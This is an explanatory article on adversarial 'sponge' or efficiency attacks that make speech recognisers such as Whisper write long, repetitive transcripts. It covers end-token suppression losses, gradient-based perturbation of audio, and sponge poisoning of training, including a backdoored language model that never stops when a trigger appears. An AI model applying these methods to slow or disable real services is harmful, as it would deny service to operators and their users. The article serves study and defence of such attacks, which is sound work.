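# Adversarial attacks that make speech recognition models produce long, repetitive transcripts, and what they cost

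## How a speech recogniser decides when to stop, and how audio can be altered to mislead it

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into text. Many current recognisers produce the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and stop when they produce a special end token. An attacker can add a faint signal, called a perturbation, to the recording that keeps the end token from appearing. The recogniser then continues producing text, often repeating the same phrase, and every extra token takes computing time. Attacks with this aim are called efficiency attacks. Older work on fooling speech recognisers mostly concerns accuracy-only attacks, which aim only to make the transcript wrong.

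In an example from *MORE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), Whisper, a recogniser made by OpenAI, correctly transcribed a clean recording as "The Roman type of all these printers is similar in character", which takes 12 tokens. After a perturbation was added to the recording, Whisper wrote 334 tokens, about 28 times as many, and nearly all of them repeated the phrase "and her voice". The researchers chose this case for display, but across the five Whisper models and two sets of 500 recordings they tested, the attack also raised the average transcript length from about 20 tokens to between roughly 200 and 330.

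Most experiments on such attacks use Whisper, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet, as described in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. Other open models are now more accurate in the languages they cover, but Whisper is still heavily used. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, estimated that its large-v3 version was downloaded about 4.6 million times a month, compared with 568,000 for the nearest open rival.

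### One clip through Whisper

Whisper works on windows of exactly 30 seconds, so the software adds 20 seconds of silence to the end of a ten-second recording. At 16,000 samples a second, the recording is a list of 160,000 numbers, and the padding brings it to 480,000. The software then measures the strength of the sound in 80 frequency bands once every 10 milliseconds, which gives 3,000 frames. If a recording is longer than 30 seconds, the software slides the window along and transcribes each stretch in turn.

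The frames go into the encoder, the half of the model that turns sound into an internal representation. Its first few layers halve the number of positions to 1,500, one for every 20 milliseconds. The rest is a Transformer, a type of neural network in which each position can use information from all the others. It processes the 1,500 positions together in a single pass. Because of the padding, the encoder does as much computation for three seconds of speech as for thirty. An attacker who alters the sound without lengthening the recording therefore cannot slow the encoder.

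The decoder, the half that writes the text, starts from a few control tokens that mark the beginning of the transcript and specify the language, the task (transcription or translation) and whether to include timestamps. Given these and the encoder's output, it assigns a probability to every token in a vocabulary of about 52,000. The software picks one token and appends it to the text, and the decoder runs again on the longer text. This kind of decoder is called autoregressive because each token depends on all the tokens before it, as well as on the audio. The loop ends when the software picks the end token, which Radford and colleagues call end-of-transcript and which is named end-of-text in the released software.

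So the number of decoder passes grows with the transcript, one pass per token, and each pass runs through every decoder layer. Radford and colleagues gave the encoder and the decoder the same number of layers in each of the five original sizes:

| Model | Layers in each half | Width | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 4 | 384 | 39 million |
| base | 6 | 512 | 74 million |
| small | 12 | 768 | 244 million |
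| medium | 24 | 1,024 | 769 million |
| large | 32 | 1,280 | 1,550 million |

A later version, turbo, keeps the large encoder but has only four decoder layers, which makes each token much cheaper.

If the model never produces an end token, a token cap stops the loop. Whisper's decoder has room for 448 tokens, including control tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Whisper* documentation, but the software running it may set a lower limit. OpenAI's code defaults to half the decoder's room, or 224 tokens per window, according to Mintlify's *decoding options* page. The sample code in Hugging Face's *whisper large v3* model card allows up to 448 new tokens. The cap therefore depends on the program running the model, which matters when interpreting attack results. OpenAI's program at its default settings would have cut the 334-token transcript off at 224 tokens.

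### Picking tokens and scoring texts

In probabilities, the loop amounts to a product. For audio x and a transcript of n tokens y₁ to yₙ, the last of them the end token, the model's probability for the whole transcript is

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given the audio and the text so far. Greedy decoding, the simplest way to choose tokens from these probabilities, takes the most probable token at every step, so the transcript ends at the first step where the end token is the most probable. Beam search, a common alternative, keeps several candidate transcripts at each step and returns the highest-scoring one.

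Suppose that after the word "character" the end token has a probability of 0.60 and a comma has 0.25. The transcript ends. If a perturbation shifts these probabilities to 0.40 and 0.45, the software writes a comma and the loop continues. The attacker only has to keep some other token more probable than the end token, not reduce the end token's probability to zero. But this has to hold at every later step too, because the transcript ends as soon as the end token is the most probable.

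Nothing in the loop checks the text against the amount of speech in the recording. Radford and colleagues describe the decoder as a language model conditioned on audio, and it can produce fluent text even when the audio contains very little information. Zolkepli ran three of OpenAI's Whisper models on 1,810 clips of room tone, music and other non-speech sound, none of them altered by an attacker. The correct transcript was empty, but all three models produced some text for every clip, sometimes only a full stop.

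The same product also lets one ask how probable the model finds a text that somebody else supplies. To score a given sentence, one feeds the decoder the sentence's own earlier tokens at each step, whatever the model would have written itself, and reads off the probability of the next one. This is teacher forcing. The usual score is the cross-entropy, the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

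CE = −(1/n) · Σ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

If the model assigns the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and the cross-entropy is about 0.34. The cross-entropy is low when the model assigns the tokens high probabilities. Since the whole text is already known, the decoder can score all its positions in one pass.

Attackers need teacher forcing because they usually can't see from the transcript whether a tiny change in the audio helped, since the model still picks the same token. The cross-entropy computed with teacher forcing changes smoothly with the audio, so an optimiser can use it to work out how to adjust the audio.

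### Which recognisers are exposed

Only recognisers that decode in a loop have this weakness. *SlothSpeech* (Haque, Shah and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the first efficiency attack on speech recognition, sorted the popular models by whether the decoder produces a fixed or a variable number of tokens for a given input.

Models based on connectionist temporal classification (CTC) produce a fixed number of labels for audio of a given length. They give each audio frame one label, either a piece of text or a "blank", and the software then merges repeated labels and deletes the blanks. The transcript can never have more labels than the audio has frames. With one label every 20 milliseconds, the transcript of a ten-second clip has at most 500. The model also computes all the labels in one pass, so an attacker who filled every frame with text would lengthen the transcript but add hardly any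 computation.

Transducers are an intermediate case. A transducer moves through the audio frame by frame and may write several tokens at one frame before going on to the next. Implementations normally limit the number of tokens per frame, so the output cannot exceed that limit times the number of frames. Without the limit, a transducer could in principle stay at one frame indefinitely, so the protection comes more from the surrounding software than from the model. Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3, the rival with 568,000 monthly downloads, is a transducer.

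In encoder-decoder models such as Whisper and Speech2Text (which Haque and colleagues also attacked), the length of the audio does not limit the length of the transcript. The output can grow until it reaches the token cap. The same is true of recognisers that pass the encoder's output to a general language model, which generates the transcript as it would any other text. These decoders may have room for many thousands of tokens, and the operator sets the cap.

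### Altering the recording

The recording is a list of samples, x, and the perturbation is a list of the same length, δ. The attacked recording is x + δ. Attackers limit the size of δ to keep it faint, and the papers state that size in two ways.

One is a bound on the peak, which means no sample of δ may be larger than a small number ε (epsilon) in either direction. On the usual scale, where samples run from −1 to 1, Gao and colleagues set ε to 0.002 in their quieter setting. In a 16-bit audio file, that is about 66 steps out of 32,768.

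The other is the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the perturbation as a whole with the recording as a whole:

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖ / ‖δ‖) decibels

Here ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared samples. A higher decibel figure means a fainter perturbation. At 35 decibels the ratio inside the brackets is about 56, so the perturbation has about 1/56 of the recording's overall amplitude and 1/3,200 of its energy. Gao and colleagues report that their bound of 0.002 gives an average of 35 decibels and a bound of 0.0035 gives 30. They say people generally cannot hear perturbations at either level, citing earlier work by three of the same authors.

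An ε from one paper and a decibel figure from another are a poor basis for comparing attacks, because the two measures do not convert cleanly into each other. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, attacked Whisper's accuracy under a peak bound of 0.005, two and a half times the 0.002 in *MORE*, yet reported a fainter perturbation than *MORE* did, at 38 decibels on average. Both papers used recordings from LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook readings. Part of the gap may come from the shape of the perturbations, since ε limits only the largest sample. A δ that stays at the limit throughout has far more energy than one that reaches it only occasionally.

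Within the bound, attackers usually search by projected gradient descent. They first choose a loss L, a number that gets smaller as the attack gets closer to its goal. They then compute the gradient of L with respect to δ, which tells for each sample whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. One step of the version in *MORE* is

δ ← clip(δ − α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε)

Each step moves every sample of δ by the same small amount α in the direction that lowers the loss, then clips any sample that has crossed the bound ε back to it. Suppose ε is 0.002, α is 0.0005, and one sample of δ is 0.0018. If raising it would lower the loss, the step raises it to 0.0023 and clipping returns it to 0.002. For a ten-second clip, each step updates all 160,000 samples at once, and the attacker repeats the step many times. Olivier and Raj used 200 steps per recording, which took about two minutes for the medium-sized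 Whisper on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

The attacker's choice of loss determines what the attack does. An attacker raises the cross-entropy of the correct transcript to get a wrong one, or lowers the cross-entropy of a particular sentence to get that sentence. An efficiency attack can use the same procedure with a loss based on the probability of the end token or on the cross-entropy of a very long text.

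To compute the gradient, the attacker works back from the loss through the decoder, the encoder and the frequency analysis to each sample of the recording. This requires the model's weights, and an attack that uses them is called a white-box attack. OpenAI publishes Whisper's code and weights under the permissive MIT License, according to its *Whisper* page on GitHub. The attacks of Gao and colleagues, Haque and colleagues, and Olivier and Raj all rely on access to the model's weights.

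### Counting errors

The standard measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The sentence about Roman type has 11 words. If a recogniser wrote "The Roman tide of these printers is very similar in character", it would have substituted one word ("tide" for "type"), deleted one ("all") and inserted one ("very"), giving a WER of 3/11, or 27%. Evaluators usually standardise spelling and punctuation first so that differences of style don't count as errors.

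A transcript can contain any number of inserted words, so its WER can exceed 100%. Olivier and Raj report 115% for one small Whisper model under attack. By the standard formula, the "and her voice" transcript would score well over 1,000%. Gao and colleagues keep extra length from raising the score by cutting each transcript to the length of the correct one before counting errors, and they cap the result at 100%. On their scale, the 334-token transcript scores 100%, and so does a wrong 14-token transcript of the same sentence, produced by an attack aimed only at accuracy. They therefore report the number of tokens alongside the WER.

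## Sponge attacks: the idea of an input built to be expensive

Researchers slowed neural networks with text and images before anyone tried it on speech recognition. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) observed that a network can take very different amounts of time and energy to process two inputs of the same size. Engineers tune chips and software for the average input, so the worst case can use far more of both. An attacker who finds inputs near the worst case can slow a service for its other users or drain a phone's battery. The researchers called these inputs sponge examples because they soak up energy. Sponge examples threaten availability, meaning whether the answer arrives in time, whereas most earlier attacks on machine learning aimed to cause wrong answers or expose private data.

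### Searching for expensive inputs

The attacker in *Sponge Examples* can submit inputs but has no physical access to the hardware. Longer texts and larger images don't count as attacks, since they obviously take more time and energy to process. Besides white-box attackers, the researchers considered two weaker kinds. An interactive black-box attacker knows nothing about the model but can query it without limit and measure the time or energy each query takes. A blind attacker cannot measure anything and has to reuse sponge examples from another model.

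For text, the researchers used a genetic algorithm. It starts with a pool of random sentences, typically 1,000, and measures how much computation or time the model uses on each. The 10% that use the most become parents. The algorithm joins the left part of one parent to the right part of another, changes some words at random, measures the new sentences and repeats. The search needs only one measurement per sentence, which can be an operation count from inside the model or a response time measured from outside.

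For images they also used L-BFGS, a gradient-based optimiser, with the loss

L = −Σ ‖aₗ‖

Here aₗ is the list of activations in layer l (the numbers its units output), and the sum runs over all layers. Lowering the loss makes the activations larger. This did not work for text, because an attacker can't change a character by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel or an audio sample.

With white-box access, the genetic search raised the energy use of a graphics processor (GPU) by these factors, relative to ordinary text of the same length:

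| Task | Characters | Random text | Sponge example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar (CoLA) | 50 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Resolving pronouns (WSC) | 50 | 13.5 | 26.6 |
| English to French (WMT14) | 15 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| English to German (WMT16) | 15 | 1.6 | 27.8 |
| English to Russian (WMT19) | 15 | 2.8 | 26.4 |

Random text takes more energy to process because unfamiliar strings split into more tokens. The word "Athazagoraphobia" takes 4 tokens, a version with one wrong letter takes 7, and a string of the same length with a slash after every letter takes 16. The extra tokens increased energy use even in the grammar and pronoun tasks, where the model writes no text. In translation, the output can also grow. Random text raised the energy for English to German by a factor of only 1.6, so most of the 27.8-fold increase probably came from longer output.

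In another run on the English-German model, GPU time rose from 0.056 to 2.414 seconds, a factor of 43. The same sponge examples worked much less well when the researchers gave them to three other translators, as a blind attacker would, and GPU time rose by factors of 1.6 to 3.3. Measurements also depend on the machine. On two servers with similar configurations, energy use and latency (response time) sometimes differed by a factor of up to ten.

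In the best-known test, the researchers ran the genetic search four times against Microsoft Azure's commercial translation service, with 50 characters per request and guided only by response time. Ordinary text took 1 millisecond on average, while the slowest sponge example took about 6 seconds. Some translations ran to thousands of characters.

The factor of 6,000 in response time compares the slowest input in the search with the average ordinary one. The baseline is also oddly low, given that an ordinary translation took 56 milliseconds on the team's own GPU. The researchers suspected that Azure was caching answers to repeated requests. If caching also shortened the baseline, the factor overstates the extra computation. But six seconds is still a long time to translate 50 characters, and all four runs found inputs that were much slower than ordinary text.

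### Removing the zeros

A sponge example can make a network use more energy by reducing the number of zeros among its activations. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Multiplying by zero contributes nothing to the result, so some specialised chips skip those multiplications. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) cites a measurement that 44% of the operations in image networks involve a zero, and a chip design that halved energy use by skipping them. If an attacker turns the zeros into small non-zero numbers, these chips have to do the multiplications, but chips that never skipped them do no extra work.

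An attacker can at most undo the energy saving from skipping zeros. Shumailov and colleagues simulated a zero-skipping chip running ResNet-18, a common image classifier. Ordinary images used 87% of the energy they would have used without skipping, so an image that left no zeros to skip could add only about 15%. The best sponge images added 3%. Across the image models, the increase was between 1% and 3%, too small to measure reliably on a GPU.

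Later work casts doubt on how much the search contributed. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) found that much simpler inputs, based on uniform surfaces, worked about as well and took a fraction of the computing time to create. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also mentions a study that could not reproduce the original image results.

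This route has mattered little for speech recognition. Gu and colleagues note that standard GPU software generally does not skip scattered zeros. Whisper also replaces ReLU with GELU, a smoother function that almost never outputs an exact zero.

The nearest case in audio involves spiking networks, whose units send pulses only when active. These networks can run on chips that use energy for each pulse. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) describes sponge attacks on such networks, tested on data that included spoken digits. Gu and colleagues report that attacks optimised for each input raised the number of operations by factors of 1.5 to 2.6 while leaving at least 98% of the predictions unchanged. The energy figures are estimates for Intel's Loihi chip, and the networks only classify short recordings rather than transcribe them.

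### Adding steps

The other way is to make the network run more times, which takes longer on any hardware. For an autoregressive decoder such as Whisper's, that means making it generate more tokens.

The room for growth is also much larger and depends on the token cap. A recogniser that normally writes 20 tokens under a cap of 448 can be made to write about 22 times as many. Gu and colleagues point out that when an attack reaches the cap, its reported factor mostly reflects how the operator configured the software. A large factor may therefore be a poor measure of how good the attack is.

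*NMTSloth* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) applied this to machine translation. It starts from a real sentence, rather than the random text used by the genetic search, and changes as little as one character or token. It uses gradients to find changes likely to delay the end token. *LLMEffiChecker* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the work, gives the example of a German sentence in which inserting the letter "b" into one word raised the translation time from 0.876 to 20.382 seconds. Gu and colleagues report that single changes of this kind increased processor time by 85% to 3,153% across three public translation systems. The long outputs were possible because 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had a cap between 500 and 600 tokens, far above the length of a normal translation.

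Image captioning brought the method closer to audio, since an attacker can change pixels by tiny amounts. Chen, Song and colleagues (2022), in *NICGSlowDown*, optimised a faint perturbation of the whole image with a loss that has two parts:

L = (1/n) · Σ [ (sᵢ(end) − s̄ᵢ) + λ · (sᵢ(oᵢ) − s̄ᵢ) ]

At step i of an n-token caption, sᵢ(end) is the end token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities. The model currently picks token oᵢ, and s̄ᵢ is the average score of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The number λ sets the weight of the second part.

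Lowering the first part makes the end token less likely. Chen and colleagues show that its gradient is the same as that of the end token's average log-probability. But as long as the words before the end stay the same, the end token may still be the most likely token there. The second part therefore lowers the scores of the words the model currently picks. Once one of those words changes, every later step continues from different text, and the caption may get longer.

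The number of decoder passes rose by up to 484%. The paper's abstract gives this figure as the increase in latency, and Gu and colleagues repeat it. Measured latency rose by at most 199% on a CPU and 290% on a GPU. Part of the gap probably comes from the image encoder, which runs once however long the caption is. Whisper's encoder also runs once per window of audio, so the percentage increase in tokens is likely to overstate the percentage increase in time there too.

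Haque, who co-wrote NMTSloth and NICGSlowDown, later led SlothSpeech, which applied this approach to speech recognition. Other researchers have since lengthened the output of models that converse in speech.

*TTSlow*, by Gao, Chen and colleagues, attacks models that do the opposite task, turning text into speech. One target, SpeechT5, generates audio piece by piece until a small classifier predicts "stop", so the attack optimizes the input to make the classifier keep predicting "continue". The other, VITS, predicts the duration of every sound in advance and then generates the audio in parallel. It has no stop signal, so the attack increases the predicted durations instead.

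The attacker can change a few characters of the text or alter the speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice. Altering the embedding made SpeechT5's audio for 100 LibriSpeech sentences 313% longer than the baseline on average, while changing the text made it 62% longer. These figures are somewhat uncertain because *TTSlow* uses the same baseline lengths for both models, so for at least one of them the baseline cannot be the model's own unattacked output.

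### Poisoning the training

Sponge poisoning trains a model to use more computation on ordinary inputs, so the attacker doesn't need to alter them. In the scenario of Cinà and colleagues, a customer hands training to an outside company and checks only the finished model's accuracy and perhaps its energy use. The dishonest trainer minimises the usual training error minus λ times an estimate of the number of non-zero activations, which rewards the model for being both accurate and wasteful. Gu and colleagues report that, on a simulated zero-skipping chip, interfering with 5% to 15% of the training updates raised energy use by a factor of up to 1.57 and kept accuracy within 3 percentage points. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) applied the method to models that run on users' devices. Poisoning can also make a model run for more steps, as with a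 language model described in the survey that never writes its end token when a trigger appears, after training on data of which less than 1% was poisoned. Nobody appears to have tried either form on speech recognition; the poisoning attacks in the survey are on image, driving and language models.

### One request instead of a flood

A typical denial-of-service attack on a network sends a server more connections or data than it can accept, and the operator defends the server by limiting the number and size of requests. A sponge example can pass both limits because it is a single well-formed request of ordinary size. Gu and colleagues compare it to an older kind of attack in which a short text forces a pattern-matching program into an enormous search. Shumailov and colleagues concluded that limits on the rate of requests do not protect a model, because the attacker can make each request use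 more computing resources without sending more requests.

A single request is still unlikely to take down a large service. It may occupy one processor for a few seconds, which matters more on a phone or in a system with a strict deadline. Against a large service, amplification reduces the number of requests an attacker needs. If a server can handle 100 ordinary requests a second, and each attack request takes as much processor time as 20 ordinary ones, five attack requests a second are enough to use all of its capacity.

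The attacker uses resources too, and Gu and colleagues criticise most papers for reporting only what the victim uses. Olivier and Raj's attack on accuracy took two minutes per recording, which suggests that making an audio perturbation can take longer than the transcription it slows down. An attacker who makes a new perturbation for every request could therefore use more computing time than the victim loses. Sending the same recording many times would spread the attacker's computing time over more requests, but this wouldn't help if the service caches its answers.

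## Suppressing the end token: the SlothSpeech attack

SlothSpeech, a 2023 attack by Haque and colleagues, adapted the NICGSlowDown loss from image captioning to speech recognition. Later attacks produce much longer transcripts, but MORE, published in 2026, still includes a version of the SlothSpeech loss.

### Replacing the length with something smooth

The attacker wants a longer transcript but can't use gradient descent directly on the number of tokens, because it only takes whole values. A tiny change to the audio nearly always leaves the length the same, say at 20 tokens, and occasionally makes it jump to 21 or 200. The gradient is zero where the length is constant and undefined where it jumps, so it can't show how to change the audio. Haque and colleagues needed a substitute that changes smoothly with the audio and tends to be low when the transcript is long.

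They chose the likelihood of the end token, averaged over all n steps of the current transcript:

L = (1/n) · Σ ℓᵢ(end)

Here ℓᵢ(end) is the end token's likelihood at step i when the model transcribes the attacked recording x + δ. Lowering L makes the end token less likely at every step.

With greedy decoding, most of these steps contribute little to the average. Chen and colleagues illustrate NICGSlowDown with a six-token caption in which the end token has a probability of 0.00 at the first four steps, 0.09 at the fifth and 0.91 at the sixth. The earlier steps still matter because changing the audio may change the words, which could make the end token the most likely choice sooner. They matter more when the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, since the output may then end at any step. *Energy-Latency Manipulation of Multi-modal Large Language Models via Verbose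 Samples* (2024) gives this reason for using the same average against models that describe images and videos.

SlothSpeech doesn't define ℓ. In NICGSlowDown, which shares four authors with SlothSpeech, ℓ means a token's score, not its probability. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. If every token's score falls by 3, the loss also falls by 3, but the probabilities stay the same and the transcript ends where it did before. NICGSlowDown avoids this by subtracting the average score of all tokens, a step missing from the SlothSpeech formula. The 2024 work on images and videos averages probabilities instead, as do the examples below.

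Haque and colleagues say they avoided the usual cross-entropy because it takes a lot of computation over a large vocabulary. Instead, they treat each step as a choice between the end token and any other token. This probably saves little, since the decoder has to score every token in the vocabulary anyway.

### Raising the runner-up

Haque and colleagues added a second term that acts only at the last step, where the end token wins. It raises the runner-up, the second most likely token there. Written with probabilities, the loss they describe is

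L = (1/n) · Σ Pᵢ(end) − Pₙ(runner-up)

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, and the first column of numbers below shows their probabilities at the last step. The other two columns show two ways an attack might change them.

| Token | Original | End token lowered | Comma raised as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| end | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| comma | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| "and" | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.15 |
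| "the" | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.05 |

If the attack lowers only the end token's score, the other three tokens share the freed probability in proportion to what they already had. The end token is still the most likely at 0.40, and the comma overtakes it only once the end token falls below 0.33. If all the freed probability goes to the comma, the comma becomes the most likely token as soon as the end token falls below 0.40, and the transcript continues.

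A real attack changes the audio, which shifts all the token scores at once, so it can't move probability between just two tokens as in the example. But the example shows why it helps to concentrate on one competing token.

SlothSpeech's second term works only on the point where the transcript stops. Unlike NICGSlowDown, SlothSpeech has no term that pushes the model to change the earlier words.

### Errors in the printed formulas

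The formula printed in SlothSpeech adds the runner-up term instead of subtracting it. Suppose the four-token example is the last step of a 20-token transcript, and the end token's probability is close to zero at the other 19 steps. The loss should fall when the comma becomes more likely than the end token, and with a minus sign it does, from −0.17 to −0.39. With the printed plus sign, it rises from 0.23 to 0.43. An optimiser lowering the printed loss would therefore reduce the comma's probability, and much of the freed probability would go to the end token.

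The plus sign is almost certainly a misprint. The accompanying text says that raising the runner-up makes the attack more effective, and the survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) also describes SlothSpeech as maximising the runner-up's probability. MORE gives the loss with a minus sign, though it uses only the last step and drops the average over the earlier ones. One guess is that the misprint comes from NMTSloth, a translation attack by some of the same researchers. Its loss adds the probabilities of the words the model currently picks, and the plus sign is correct there because the attack is meant to lower those probabilities.

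The formulas also disagree about the weight c, which balances the length of the transcript against the size of the perturbation. The main equation is

‖δ‖ + c · L

while the printed algorithm uses

L + c · ‖δ‖

A larger c makes the attack more aggressive under the first and the perturbation fainter under the second. All the reported experiments used c = 1, which makes the two identical. The algorithm also adds the gradient to the recording at each step, which would raise the loss instead of lowering it. Anyone reimplementing SlothSpeech from the formulas alone would have to correct these signs.

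### Keeping the longest transcript

The search runs for 100 iterations on each recording. In each one, the attacker

1. runs the recogniser on the current version of the recording and notes the probabilities at every step;
2. computes the loss from the end token, the runner-up and the size of the perturbation;
3. uses the gradient to adjust the recording;
4. transcribes the adjusted recording and saves it if its transcript is the longest so far.

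At the end, the attacker keeps the saved recording, which may come from any iteration. This matters because the loss is only a substitute for length, so an adjustment can make the end token less likely on average and still shorten the transcript.

Haque and colleagues state the problem with a firm limit on the size of δ, but their algorithm only adds a penalty for size to the loss and never clips the perturbation to that limit. The perturbation can therefore be larger on some recordings than on others. Results are easier to compare at a fixed loudness when an attack clips every sample, as MORE does.

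### The experiments

Haque and colleagues attacked three models available on Hugging Face: Whisper, Speech2Text and Speech2Text2. They used recordings from LibriSpeech, from VCTK (English sentences read by many speakers) and from a telephone-speech collection on the OpenSLR site. They do not state which size of Whisper they attacked or how many recordings they used.

They set the token cap to 1,001, but lowered it to about 500 for Speech2Text2 on VCTK and OpenSLR because longer outputs overloaded the graphics processor. Whisper is limited to 448 tokens, so the higher cap made no difference.

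For comparison, the researchers added Gaussian noise, which is random rather than optimised against a model. On average, the attack's perturbations were about as large as the noise, with slightly higher peaks. The paper reports no signal-to-noise ratio or listening test, so the experiments don't show that the perturbations were inaudible.

The attack had two versions. One penalised the perturbation's overall size and the other its largest sample. These are the averages for the first version:

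| Recordings | Model | Tokens, original | Tokens, attacked | Time, original (ms) | Time, attacked (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | Speech2Text | 22 | 1,001 | 218 | 8,722 |
| LibriSpeech | Whisper | 23 | 43 | 376 | 637 |
| LibriSpeech | Speech2Text2 | 24 | 153 | 567 | 10,722 |
| OpenSLR | Speech2Text | 91 | 1,001 | 932 | 8,767 |
| OpenSLR | Whisper | 22 | 37 | 376 | 600 |
| OpenSLR | Speech2Text2 | 24 | 316 | 893 | 16,101 |
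| VCTK | Speech2Text | 22 | 1,001 | 242 | 10,091 |
| VCTK | Whisper | 18 | 32 | 308 | 499 |
| VCTK | Speech2Text2 | 18 | 261 | 720 | 12,704 |

Haque and colleagues say in their abstract that SlothSpeech can raise latency to 40 times its normal value. That figure comes from Speech2Text on LibriSpeech, where the token count rose by a factor of 45. Whisper's latency rose by a factor of only 1.7 and its token count by a factor of 1.9. The survey by Gu and colleagues repeats the factor of 40 for speech recognition in general, which could lead readers to overestimate the attack's effect on Whisper.

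Every attacked Speech2Text recording in the table reached the cap, so a cap of 500 would have roughly halved the increase in tokens.

The attack made Speech2Text run to the cap every time, but the model sometimes did so without any attack. On OpenSLR, at least one original recording produced 1,001 tokens, and the average was 91, about four times the average on the other two collections. If normal transcripts there were also about 22 tokens long, roughly 7% of the original recordings must have reached the cap to produce that average. On VCTK, Gaussian noise alone pushed at least one recording to the cap and raised the average from 22 to 33 tokens.

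The timings for Speech2Text2 are hard to interpret because something other than the number of tokens must have affected them. On LibriSpeech, the version of the attack that penalised the largest sample produced 430 tokens on average, compared with 153 for the other, yet both took about 10.7 seconds. Random noise tripled the average response time while adding only five tokens, and one noisy recording took a minute.

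### Why Whisper's transcripts grew so little

A few Whisper transcripts did become very long. On VCTK, the longest went from 50 tokens to 441, close to Whisper's limit, and on OpenSLR the longest reached 366. The averages stayed between 32 and 43, so most transcripts must have remained far below the limit. The limit therefore can't explain why Whisper did so much better than the other models.

Whisper is vulnerable to other attacks. Olivier and Raj had made it write sentences of their choice, with perturbations at 35 to 45 decibels. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes Whisper as highly vulnerable and cites attacks that mute it by placing a short sound before the speech, so that it produces no transcript. Muting requires the end token to appear early, so altered audio can influence when Whisper stops, at least by making it stop sooner.

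Haque and colleagues report that Whisper is more robust but don't explain why. Training on 680,000 hours of audio may have made its decoder stop more reliably when the speech ends. This fits the results on unattacked recordings, where Whisper never exceeded 98 tokens, with or without random noise, while Speech2Text sometimes reached 1,001. But the models differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested this explanation by changing only the training data.

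The loss may also give the optimiser too little gradient signal. Gao and colleagues argue that the end token provides a much sparser gradient than ordinary words do, because the signal comes mainly from one token at one step. SlothSpeech's runner-up term also acts only on the current last step. If the transcript grows by only a few tokens each time the attack suppresses an ending, the attack has to keep suppressing new ones, and 100 iterations may not be enough. With Speech2Text, suppressing the end token once might be enough to start a transcript that never ends.

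Suppressing the end token achieved more in later experiments. When Gao and colleagues ran SlothSpeech on five sizes of Whisper, it produced average transcripts of 35 to 188 tokens, depending on the model and the recordings. They appear to have used their own implementation, because SlothSpeech's scores on the smallest model exactly match those of MORE with the other two parts of its loss removed. In *Never Stop Speaking*, Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used a loss based only on the end token to attack two models that converse in speech. Average outputs rose from about 200 to about 860 tokens, under a cap of 1,024. They ran 200 iterations per recording, twice as many as Haque and colleagues. A weak loss is therefore unlikely to fully explain the weaker earlier results. The number of iterations, the limit on the perturbation and the decoder may all matter.

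The transcripts that grow often contain repeated phrases, although SlothSpeech's loss has no term that rewards repetition. In one example from Gao and colleagues, SlothSpeech made Whisper write "The Roman type of all these" twice and then "We're still in a learning career" four times. In another, Whisper transcribed a long sentence about medieval craftsmen almost correctly, then repeated "Yeah, you're not" until the transcript reached 114 tokens.

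## Why decoders fall into repetition loops

Autoregressive decoders get stuck repeating themselves even when nobody has tampered with the input. An attacker who makes a recogniser miss the end of a sentence may not have to keep the transcript going word by word, because a decoder that falls into a repetition loop tends to stay in it. MORE, the strongest of the attacks on Whisper, directly optimises the audio to produce repeated text.

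### Each copy makes the next more likely

Most of the explanation comes from experiments on text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, trained a 750-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia articles. With greedy decoding, 14.5% of the sentences it generated duplicated another sentence in the same passage, compared with 0.1% or less in human text. One generated passage about a lunar crater repeated the crater's location over and over in the same words.

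To find out why, Xu and colleagues fed the model a sentence repeated 100 times and recorded the probability of each word in each copy. With "I love oranges", for example, they would compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words. In all three sets, a single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the words. The average probability rose with further copies, then levelled off. They call this the self-reinforcement effect.

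Random strings showed the effect too, so the model was copying from its context rather than recalling familiar phrases. But the probability of repetition rose faster and levelled off higher for sentences that were more probable to begin with. Greedy decoding favours probable sentences, so it tends to produce the ones that reinforce themselves most strongly.

The invented figures below illustrate how this could affect the end token. The decoder has just finished a phrase and can start it again, stop, or write something else.

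| Copies so far | Start the phrase again | End token | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

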